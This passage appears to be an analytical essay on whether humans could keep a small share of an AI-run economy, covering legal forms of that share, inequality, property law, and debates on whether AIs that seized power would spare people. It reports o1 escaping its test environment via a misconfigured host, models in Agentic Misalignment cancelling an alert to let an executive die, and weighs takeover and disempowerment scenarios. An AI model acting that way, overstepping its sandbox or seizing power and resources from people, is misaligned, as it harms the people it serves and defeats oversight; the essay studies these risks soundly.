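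The 90% figure is roughly right if benefits to humans rise with the logarithm of their resources, as happiness seems to rise with income. Ord estimates that all the stars in the reachable universe emit about 4 × 10^46 watts. If each person's benefit is zero at the 100 watts a body needs and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in power, then C is about 88% as good as A for 8 billion people. If people's wants are limited, C is closer to 100% as good.

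However, the result depends on the size of the economy. If the economy has only the Sun's output, C is 73% as good as A. In a 2,000-terawatt economy on Earth, C would give each person 25 watts, and everyone would starve. The agreement would therefore also need an absolute minimum, because a percentage that is generous in the long run could be too small to keep people alive in the early decades.

For a supporter of super-beneficiaries, 0.01% is also a great deal to give up. It amounts to 2 million galaxies and is 100,000 times the billionth that Greenblatt gives as an upper limit on the share of resources needed to preserve Earth. Someone who is certain that only total well-being matters has no moral reason to give humans so much. Shulman and Bostrom base their case for it on moral uncertainty, respect for different values, and the advantages of a bargain.

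The bargain is the easiest of these to quantify. If each side has an even chance of getting everything and regards the other side's victory as worthless, each can expect 50% of what it wants from a contest. Under C, the supporters of super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and the humans get about 88%. Both sides should accept the deal at those odds, but a side that is more than 99.99% sure of winning would do better to refuse it, unless it values the other side's interests or doubts its own morality. Shulman and Bostrom consider such an arrangement harder to keep stable than to describe.

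### Whose values set the price

Many arguments about how much value an AI economy would lose treat a small fraction as a small amount, or a large amount as a large fraction, without saying whose values they use to measure the loss. For example, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars. The commenter suggests that it might slow its industrial expansion to keep people alive, since 8 million stars are worth far more to it than the solar system.

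But if the reachable universe has 10^22 stars, nearly 60,000 of them become unreachable every second. This AI would wait a little over two minutes before it lost more than the lives were worth to it. Across Ord's range for the number of stars, the wait runs from about 14 seconds to 23 minutes. Another AI that also cares slightly about humans would wait more than five years if it were willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them, however much that came to.

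*The precipice* (Ord 2020) argues that humanity should decide how soon to set out for other galaxies by considering the fraction of them it would lose by waiting. This is right when everything at stake grows with the total number of galaxies. If waiting a year improved the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion, it would be worth losing three galaxies, or three million if the universe were a million times as large. The fraction is a poor guide when one side of the comparison is fixed, as the lives of 8 billion people are. Someone who values every possible life equally may then think that saving those people isn't worth losing three galaxies. On a strict person-affecting view, the possible inhabitants of those galaxies don't count, so losing the galaxies matters only if people who already exist would have used them.

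## Choosing a legal form for the human share and testing its security

Even if an AI economy could support everyone at almost no cost, many people could still be left destitute. As long as humans own or govern that economy, who gets the money and whether they can enforce their claim to it depend heavily on the legal form of the human share.

### Five forms the share could take

| Form | What happens as the AI economy grows | Who can take it away |
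|---|---|---|
| Private shareholdings | Their value rises, but they become a smaller fraction of all capital if others save more or earn higher returns | Legislators, company insiders and fraudsters |
| Public wealth fund | It keeps pace if it reinvests enough and can buy into new firms | The government that controls it |
| Tax on capital, paid out to everyone | It keeps pace as long as the tax rate holds | Legislators, or owners who move or hide their capital |
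| Guaranteed computing power | A fixed amount becomes a tiny fraction of the total, while a fixed percentage keeps pace | Whoever runs the data centers |
| Reserved territory | Its area stays the same while its market value rises | Whoever has the force to enter it |

Many people already hold shares in companies, directly or through pensions. Suppose all capital doubles every year, and a shareholder sells 5% of a broad portfolio each year to live on while everyone else reinvests everything. After 14 years, the shareholder's fraction of all capital has halved, but the portfolio is worth about 8,000 times as much. Owning the wrong companies and selling too fast are greater dangers than this shrinking fraction. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how quickly people spend their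 assets, because those people and their heirs will have nothing else to live on.

A public wealth fund would own assets on everyone's behalf and pay out part of the returns. It would cover people who own nothing, and nobody could gamble away their part of it. Trammell and Patel point out that even a state that owned all capital would not have to plan production, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete. But a single government can raid the fund or stop paying people it dislikes. A tax on capital is similarly insecure, since each new legislature can change the rate.

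Guaranteed computing power would work much like a wage. In Restrepo's model, someone with enough compute to replace ten people could rent it out for ten people's wages. Whether this income would cover food and land is as uncertain as it is for wages. The guarantee should promise an amount of computing each year, not particular machines. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips depreciate by 30% a year, which would leave less than 3% of their value after ten years.

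A reserved territory provides land and sunlight directly, so its residents depend less on prices elsewhere. But as land becomes scarcer, outsiders gain more from taking it. If residents can sell their plots, they could also gradually sell off the whole territory.

### Why enough on average may not be enough for each person

Suppose an AI economy produces a million times today's world output of about $120 trillion a year. Its owners reinvest almost everything, and only 0.001% of output reaches people as dividends. Those dividends would still total ten times today's world output, or $150,000 a year for each of 8 billion people.

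Dividends, however, go to shareholders. The table divides them in proportion to American households' holdings of listed shares, using figures from Trammell and Patel. This is probably too optimistic for the world as a whole, because many countries have few shareholders.

| Group | Part of all dividends | Average per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% | $8.1 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | $650,000 |
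| Next 40% | 6% | $22,500 |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | $3,000 |

Even the last figure hides a difference within the poorest half. In the United States, 42% of people own no shares. If the same were true worldwide and these people all belonged to the poorest half, nearly 3.4 billion people would receive nothing, and the rest of that half would receive about $19,000 on average.

Paying $50,000 a year to everyone who owns nothing would take only 0.00014% of the economy's output. But if the money came out of other people's dividends, it would take 14% of those dividends, and shareholders could resist that strongly.

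### How automation could widen the gap

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to turn inequality of wealth into inequality of income. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for listed shares. Wages currently keep incomes more equal than wealth. Once nearly all income comes from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

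Inequality would settle there if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. But the rich tend to save a larger fraction, and they can afford better advice and investments closed to small savers, so the gap could keep growing. Homeowners might not be protected either. About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in real estate, and an ordinary house in Kansas City is of little use to an automated economy. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which suggests that most of what homeowners have paid for isn't land.

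Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by combining imported machinery with underused labor, but that labor would no longer be an advantage. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital it starts with.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Part of the argument is that small savers can't buy into the fastest-growing companies. Trammell and Patel note that the sultan of Oman can invest in the AI developer xAI, while an American saving through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, can't do so directly. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

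Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares for roughly $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Anthropic planned to reserve 15 to 20% of the offered shares for individuals, compared with the usual 5 to 10% (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*). Index funds should eventually give many more savers a small stake through their 401(k) plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

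Anthropic's listing is evidence against the prediction that AI returns will stay private. Even before the listing, small investors had some access through investment trusts. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026) lists five trusts that held Anthropic shares, though the largest holding made up only 7.5% of the trust's assets.

But the listing came after much of the company's growth in value. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) put its valuation at close to $300 billion in December 2025, and by the offering it was about $1.7 trillion. Some of the increase may be new money from investors, but early investors received most of the gains. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, so individuals could buy at most about 1% of the company at the offer price. People with no savings to invest gain nothing from a public listing.

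### Whether to tax capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital can keep inequality from becoming extreme. They want it to be global, because owners could move their capital out of any country that taxed it heavily. They acknowledge that the tax would slow growth. Taxes on land and other natural resources would avoid both problems, but could not raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5% of world income.

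Limiting inequality takes far more revenue than keeping everyone comfortable. In an economy 100 times today's, 5% of output is five times everything the world now produces, or $75,000 a year for each of 8 billion people. A resource tax might therefore raise too little to limit inequality as Trammell and Patel want, but still raise ample revenue for a human share.

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labor's share of income falls to zero only in extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or the return on new capital must stay above what savers demand, no matter how much capital already exists. Otherwise, capital's share might stop rising at 70 or 80%.

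Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 3% a year after tax, and machines lose 30% of their value a year. Without the tax, a machine must bring in 33% of its price each year to be worth buying. If the government takes half of the return after depreciation, the machine must bring in 36%. Firms stop buying machines that would bring in between 33% and 36%, workers have less equipment, and wages fall.

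This is a good argument against high capital taxes while most people still live on wages. It matters less once most people have no wages to lose, or if the tax is small. A 0.1% tax on the same return would raise the requirement from 33% to only 33.003%, and in a large enough economy the revenue could support everyone.

### Replies that question the premises

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they satisfy everyone's material wants. Ownership does matter if owners decide whom the robots serve. Thompson also finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025. He expects people to keep paying for other people's work because it is human.

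Trammell examines that last possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human work. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as humans. But if K keeps growing while L stays fixed, more machine-made goods eventually add almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to human work.

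Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to fall. Natural beaches and raw materials will stay scarce too, and people and governments may keep spending on things they use to compete, such as weapons and lawyers. Time is also limited, so people may skip a free concert if a machine offers something they enjoy more. Even if labor's share stays substantial, a few star performers might earn most of it. Paid human work could be a welcome supplement for some people, but it can't guarantee everyone a share.

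In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks they hide the real problem by assuming that humans go on owning most capital and that governments can still collect taxes. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. They might also agree to take what humans have left while respecting one another's property. He doesn't much mind if someone else owns a galaxy, and thinks a very small tax would make everyone rich "if you can actually stay in control and enforce that tax."

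### The optimistic case

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people will become much richer even if wages collapse. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare future humans with the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. They suggest that after full automation, everyone could have thousands of robots working for them.

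Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. For about 265 million adults, that comes to roughly $40 trillion a year, or 13% of the larger economy's output. The same payments would become a tiny share only with much more growth, falling to 0.013% if output were 10,000 times today's.

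Barnett and colleagues also expect small holdings of capital to be enough for a comfortable retirement. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this unlikely in rich democracies, where public social spending has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35%. They take the failure of the rich to stop this rise as evidence that the rich have limited political power. They also point to child labor, which largely disappeared once machines had made families rich enough to do without it.

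These trends show that as societies get richer, they spend more on people who don't work. But those people have had unusually good protection. Children's parents vote, as do pensioners, and younger workers support pensioners partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Hardly any of this protection would extend to people whose support depended on AI systems.

Qatar's citizens are a minority that the state chooses to favor. Their example shows that such a group can live well on other people's work, but not that everyone will belong to one. Someone in a poor country with no AI industry might have no claim on any government that could pay.

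### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw the opposite lesson from states that live on oil. A government that gets its money from oil needs little from its citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions now serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could end all of these dependencies at roughly the same time:

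- If AI profits provide most tax revenue, governments have less reason to educate people or keep them productive.
- If machines staff the police and army, there are fewer humans who can refuse an order, and revolts become easier to prevent.
- If AI systems write and interpret the law, people may need other AI systems to tell them what their rights are.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but gradually lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first can lead to the second if people need political influence to protect their income. Redistribution by the state doesn't fully solve this, because people then depend on a government that no longer needs them instead of on employers. A public fund or a capital tax supports people who own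 nothing, but gives the government more power over everyone.

Trammell and Patel doubt that democracy has to collapse when labor loses its value. They suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do a lot of damage, for example with engineered viruses. In a comment below the essay, Kulveit replied that such weapons threaten humans much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to keep fewer people, under closer control. This seems right, and it makes the ability to do damage a very poor way to secure the human share.

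The oil comparison is less decisive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on ordinary taxpayers, at least while humans still run the courts and the army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of gradual disempowerment, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The case for a cheap retirement assumes it too, so this criticism offers little reassurance here.

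### Whether AI systems would keep property law for their own sake

Hanson thinks law could protect people who have nothing left to offer. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares humanity to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need the locals to respect property, but not to share their values. If robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans, Hanson expects "retirement income" to buy people a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe. But unlike most retirees, humanity couldn't move if it chose badly.

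In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AI systems might keep to such a law. Property rights let owners invest without fear of being robbed. If a coalition of AIs robbed humans, each member would have to wonder whether it was next. Assadi therefore wants AIs to have property to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also recommends letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from trade than from attacking each other. But as Assadi points out, Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labor, which retired humans wouldn't be selling.

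Assadi names three situations in which the protection fails. A single AI might dominate and have no other owners to reassure. AIs might coordinate almost perfectly and so not need property law to keep the peace among themselves. Or AIs might settle on a rule that only AIs can own things. Assadi considers all three less likely if AI systems join the human economy gradually, and puts the chance of a sudden explosion in software capabilities at 5 to 10%.

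The historical evidence is mixed. The other American states could easily seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal wealth, but they would get only about $3,000 per person and would frighten every other owner. Alaskans also vote and have relatives elsewhere, so this isn't a clean test. The Cherokee had treaties with the US government and had adopted the farming methods it encouraged, but the government still removed them from their land. Assadi argues that this was a costly mistake because other tribes stopped trusting American offers. But white Americans went on trusting their own property law, which suggests that a society can rob one group without making everyone else feel unsafe.

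### Losing a share through tax, fraud or new law

AI systems or governments could empty human accounts without abolishing human property, by imposing a tax that treated everyone alike. In Barnett's example, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital raises land rents about 500-fold. If the land under a home now rents for $2,000 a year, it would then rent for $1 million, and a tax of half the rent would be $500,000. An owner with an income of $150,000 would have to leave, and server racks could replace the home. If the government divided the revenue from all land equally among people, the owner of an average home would receive more than they paid, because businesses would pay the tax too. The danger depends on who receives the revenue and whether homes are exempt.

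Fraud could erode the human share more slowly. People might have to rely on AI advisers to understand contracts they couldn't check themselves. Suppose fraud and bad deals cost people 2% of their holdings every year. Hardly anyone would notice while capital was doubling every year. But once growth stopped, if people spent all their returns, the same losses would leave 0.004% of the original holdings after 500 years.

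New laws could also redefine ownership. A legislature might require owners to manage their assets actively, or cancel the claims of people who failed a competence test. Human majorities could block such laws only while their votes controlled the government.

### Whether a smaller claim is safer

A small claim gives others little reason to take it, but its holders may also have little power to defend it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that taking someone's property pays if it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. A retired person produces nothing for others, so only the cost of stealing protects that person. For the rest of the economy as a whole, taking the human share pays if

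h > p × L + r

where h is the human share of the economy's wealth, p is the chance that taking it destroys trust in other owners' property, L is the fraction of the economy lost if that happens, and r is the damage people could do by resisting, as a fraction of the economy.

Suppose people can't resist, so r is zero, and a collapse of trust would destroy a tenth of the economy. If humans own 20%, taking their share is profitable even if the collapse is certain. If they own 0.001%, taking it is a net loss if the chance of collapse is above 1 in 10,000. On these assumptions, a smaller claim is much safer, which supports Hanson.

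But individual companies or factions would decide whether to take the human share, not the economy as a whole. A company that owns a thousandth of the economy and could take the entire human share would keep all the gains and bear only a thousandth of the losses from a collapse. Only a chance of collapse above 10% would deter it. In the dividend example, 0.001% of output is ten times everything the world produces today, so even a tiny share could be extremely valuable to one company or faction. Courts and police would have to prevent such a seizure, and people would need some influence over those institutions.

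The chance of collapse may also be very low. If a law applied only to humans, or a land tax treated everyone alike, AI owners would have little reason to fear for their own property. One way to raise the chance of collapse is to have humans and AI systems hold the same kinds of assets, in the same funds and under the same rules, so that nobody could easily empty one group's accounts without threatening the other's. This would work best if AI systems owned a lot, but the more they owned, the less power people would have to stop a law separating the two groups.

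## Asking whether AI systems in power would pay a tiny cost

Property law and votes protect the human share of output only while people can enforce them. If AI systems held all the power, people would keep only what the AIs chose to leave them. The low cost of supporting humanity would then matter only if an AI had some reason to support people. The debate is therefore mainly about how likely an AI is to have such a reason and how strong the reason would need to be.

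### The billionaire comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues against a claim popular among people who want faster AI development, that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In his analogy, $77 is as small a share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, but that doesn't mean Arnault will send you $77. Arnault could spend it on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase much better than his fortune would.

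Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on.

The comparison assumes that some AI wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for an AI that took a few gigawatts and stopped. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. Training AIs on harder problems also tends to make them more persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a misconfigured control system on the host machine, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer.

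Persisting at an assigned task, as o1 did, is different from wanting a star's whole output. But the argument doesn't require every AI to be ambitious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that if even some of the AIs in power want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others restrain them.

### Why comparative advantage does not secure a share

People might also hope to trade for their sunlight. According to the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

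| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To supply itself without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To supply itself with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose instead that Freedonia can build workers as productive as its own and lacks only land to put them on. In the 50 hours that Sylvania needs to supply itself, those workers could make about 58 hot dogs and 58 buns on Sylvania's land. Trading still saves Freedonia one hour compared with leaving Sylvania alone, but Freedonia would gain far more by taking the land.

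*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) states the missing condition more exactly. Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, which assumes that each side owns itself and is free to refuse. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted to divide wine and cloth production efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on what he wanted. Horses could never refuse either. A reader of the essay puts the number of horses in the United States at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million now. Horses haven't become competitive with tractors again, so the increase since 1959 presumably has more to do with people who enjoy riding.

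Even if nobody uses force, wages may be too low to live on, as Barnett argued. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them. Hiring people could also make an AI worse off. If a toddler offers to cook dinner for free with $77 worth of your ingredients, you may be better off refusing.

In the discussion below *Comparative advantage and AI*, one commenter argues that differences in power are not what usually prevents trade. People would happily give mosquitoes stored blood if they stopped biting, and this might be cheaper than exterminating them, but mosquitoes can't make agreements, whereas humans and AIs can. This is a fair correction to the claim that the strong never trade with the weak, but the mosquitoes do have something to offer, because they can stop biting. Retired humans would sell no labor, and if they couldn't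 threaten anyone, they could offer only land and sunlight, which an AI in power could take. Exterminating humans would take resources only once, while the land and energy would be useful to the AI for as long as it kept growing.

### Three replies to the billionaire comparison

Readers of the essay objected that Arnault gives money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of his $170 billion and more than a million times the fraction of sunlight that Earth needs. It would have been correct to predict that a man that rich would spare a little for the less fortunate. An earlier version of the argument, which used Bill Gates as the example, included the reply that Gates gives for his own purposes, not to whoever asks.

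A related objection is that Arnault refuses strangers partly because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to each of 8 billion people would cost more than $600 billion. But there is only one humanity, and Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Eliezer Yudkowsky's defenders replied that this singles out humans arbitrarily, since an AI might also hear from countless earlier generations of machines that each wanted a planet. However, an AI could grant 22 million requests the size of Earth's before giving up 1% of the Sun's light, so only an enormous number of claimants would make refusal necessary.

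Other readers pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have. One suggested a different comparison, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into one that makes $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree.

These replies show that Arnault is a poor example of someone who refuses small favors. They give much less reason to think an AI would grant such favors, because they rely on ordinary human sympathy and fairness. Yudkowsky meant only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal that doesn't interest it. That refutes the argument from the size of the solar system, but leaves open whether an AI would care slightly about people.

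### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about whether AI systems in power would spend even a tiny fraction of their resources on humans. Christiano defined kindness as, roughly, the fraction of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thought that humans spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. A millionth of world output is about $120 million a year. A trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to keep people alive in some form. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than that. Christiano found their confidence unwarranted because humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, exceed that level by a factor of more than a million.

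Christiano pointed out that humans evolved to be kind without anyone intending it, so AIs might become kind even if, as Soares might say, nobody knows how to give them the values we want. If human kindness is a side effect of caring for relatives and babies, kindness in AIs could be a side effect of training, which rewards them for treating people well. Christiano also didn't think he was picking an arbitrary human trait, as he would be if he predicted that AIs will like ice cream, because any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it.

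Christiano also argued that the messier an AI's motives are, the more likely they are to include some kindness. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate drives, and each has a 0.1% chance of including some concern for weaker beings. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one drive does is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

But the same training produces all the drives, so they probably aren't independent. Messy motives could also include some that are bad for people. Another participant in the debate asked why an AI whose motives were one-trillionth kindness wouldn't also have one-trillionth enjoyment of its enemies' suffering.

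Soares mainly doubted that a slight concern for weaker beings would take a form that people would want. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, but only the most careful people might wish for things that left them alive and well. It might satisfy a baby's preferences without letting the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans themselves are kind in the required sense. He expected that if people met an immature alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of fulfilling the desires it already had. He and Yudkowsky make a similar argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI has to hit a narrow target by caring about people "in precisely the right way".

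Christiano answered that someone who wants to help another creature normally finds out whether it objects. He argued that you don't need a complete theory of what people would want on reflection to know that they don't want you to kill them. In response, Soares said he now thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans alive but warp them in some direction it preferred.

Christiano seems to have the better argument about survival, because few ways of caring about people's preferences involve killing everyone. Soares has the stronger argument about whether people would live well. An AI that cares only slightly about people has little reason to work out what is good for them when it could help in a cruder way, and people might have no way to correct its mistakes.

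Christiano also conceded some force to the counterargument that training could eliminate kindness in AIs if being kind made them perform worse. Evolution shaped most human motives before humans were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. Soares made a related point about skill in *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggesting that people leave cows intact partly because they can't yet turn the parts into anything more useful.

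### Slight care and a slight share of resources

Even an AI that prefers people to survive might not give up any resources to save them. Suppose it values each galaxy at 1 unit and humanity's survival at 0.01 units. If sheltering people delays its expansion by a month, it loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or 0.25 units, so it lets them die. It would save them if it valued their survival at 1 unit, which is still only one part in 20 billion of the value it places on the reachable universe.

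"Caring a trillionth" can therefore describe two kinds of AI. One sets aside a trillionth of its resources for people, as a government might fund a minor department. The other compares helping people with the best alternative each time it uses resources, and gives people nothing if the alternative is always better. Christiano's definition describes the first kind. Humans often behave that way because a society contains many people with different priorities, but a single AI with more unified goals might behave like the second.

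### What trained models can show

Today's AI models are the closest available evidence about what future AIs will value. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* finds them encouraging. The commenter argues that developers don't have to define empathy because they train models on human writing and many examples of good behavior, and says the resulting models are more empathetic than expected. This was a reply to the argument that it is especially difficult to train an AI to help people rather than make them think it has helped.

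Kind behavior in a chatbot is weak evidence of kindness in an AI that has taken over. Developers reward models for treating people well, so a model that cares about people and one that only pursues high scores would usually act alike. A model that seeks approval might also keep seeking it in a form nobody wants. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that fills computers with crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work.

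Bad behavior is also weak evidence. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put models in an artificial scenario where an executive who planned to replace them was trapped in a server room. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the emergency alert that would have saved the executive. This shows that other motives could outweigh their concern for human life when the two conflicted directly. But an AI that valued people at a billionth of everything else would also have let the executive die, and it might still spare humanity if that meant giving up only a trillionth of its resources.

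Tests of preferences have a similar problem of scale. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They found that GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. This suggests that models can acquire fairly consistent values that their developers never intended, and that these can include valuing human lives. The result doesn't show whether a much more capable successor would retain a concern as small as a trillionth after years of further training and reflection.

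Developers are aiming for much more than slight kindness. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models, in which it explains why Claude should behave well instead of only listing rules. The constitution is not evidence that the models have the values Anthropic wants them to have. Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgements for now, because training may have left it with mistaken values.

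Such attempts might still help if they only partly succeed. An AI could end up with enough ambition to take power and enough concern for people to keep them alive. But a takeover would itself be a sign that training went wrong. The same reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks any training good enough to give an AI real concern for humans would probably also have prevented the takeover. This seems too strong, because a trillionth of concern is far less than developers are trying to instill. How reassuring today's models are therefore depends largely on whether training tends to fail partially or completely.

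### Rewards from aliens or simulators

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and has a small chance of one day selling for much more. Sparing people could also show alien AIs that this one doesn't betray those it has dealt with, though other commenters doubted that aliens would see it that way. An AI that kept humans only to sell them could also store scans of their brains, which would preserve what it hoped to sell without giving anyone a life.

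In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humans reward AI for sparing them. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose that humans in some worlds succeed in building AI that shares their values. They could use part of their wealth to simulate societies where AI is about to take over. If a simulated AI spared its humans, they would give it ten real planets to use as it liked. If it didn't, it would get at most a server to run on. An AI that really had taken over would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations, and might spare people in case it was.

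Matolcsi compares the ten planets with the one planet that the AI gives up, but this leaves out the much larger cost of delay. For an AI that wants as many resources as possible across all worlds, the plan works if

P > c × F / S

where P is the fraction of its resources that a successful civilization pays out in total, c is the fraction an AI loses by sparing people, and F / S is the number of worlds that AIs take over for each one where humans succeed. Suppose successful civilizations pay out a billionth of what they have. If sparing people delays an AI by a month, humans must succeed in at least 1.5% of worlds. If it takes a year, they must succeed in about 15%.

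Soares objected that success may be much rarer than our own uncertainty suggests. If humanity needed 75 separate coin flips to go its way, it would succeed in about one world in 4 × 10^22. Even if the winners gave away 10^22 stars, they could secure only a quarter of a star for each losing world. Matolcsi replied that the AI should consider all the worlds that could have developed from 200 years ago, not just from today, which makes success in some of them much more likely. Soares also thought the winners would prefer to use their resources for something else, but Matolcsi thought a small minority could provide the resources, and said he would do so himself.

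The proposal also requires the AI to commit to sparing people before it is smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, and simulators to refuse the reward to any AI that checks first. The AI must also guess that its simulators want people alive and free. These conditions make the proposal more a reason for hope than a secure claim, though Greenblatt counts outside rewards among the main reasons an AI might keep people alive.

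### Putting probabilities on survival

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that there is an 85% chance they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at 20%. Together these give

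0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which improves the odds slightly.

A small motive to save people can fail if the AIs are impatient or racing one another. It might also fail through neglect. Human organizations rarely get around to very low priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these would take few resources. AIs might be better at this, but Greenblatt thinks it possible that they would slightly prefer to save people and still never do it.

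Even if supporting people takes few resources, they could also die from other causes. AIs might kill people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, and being willing to use a billionth of their resources to keep people alive would do little to stop them. Greenblatt's estimates all assume that a takeover happens.

| Cause of death | Chance of human extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
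| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

He counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without consent, so these figures already include some of Soares's warped humans.

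The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader who imagined the crude simulated humans gives AIs no more than a 10 to 15% chance of caring even a little, and thinks most of that chance comes from possible dealings with aliens. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68% to 12%. Neither the 85% nor the 15% comes from a model or data, so the calculation is more useful for showing where the disagreement lies than for settling it.

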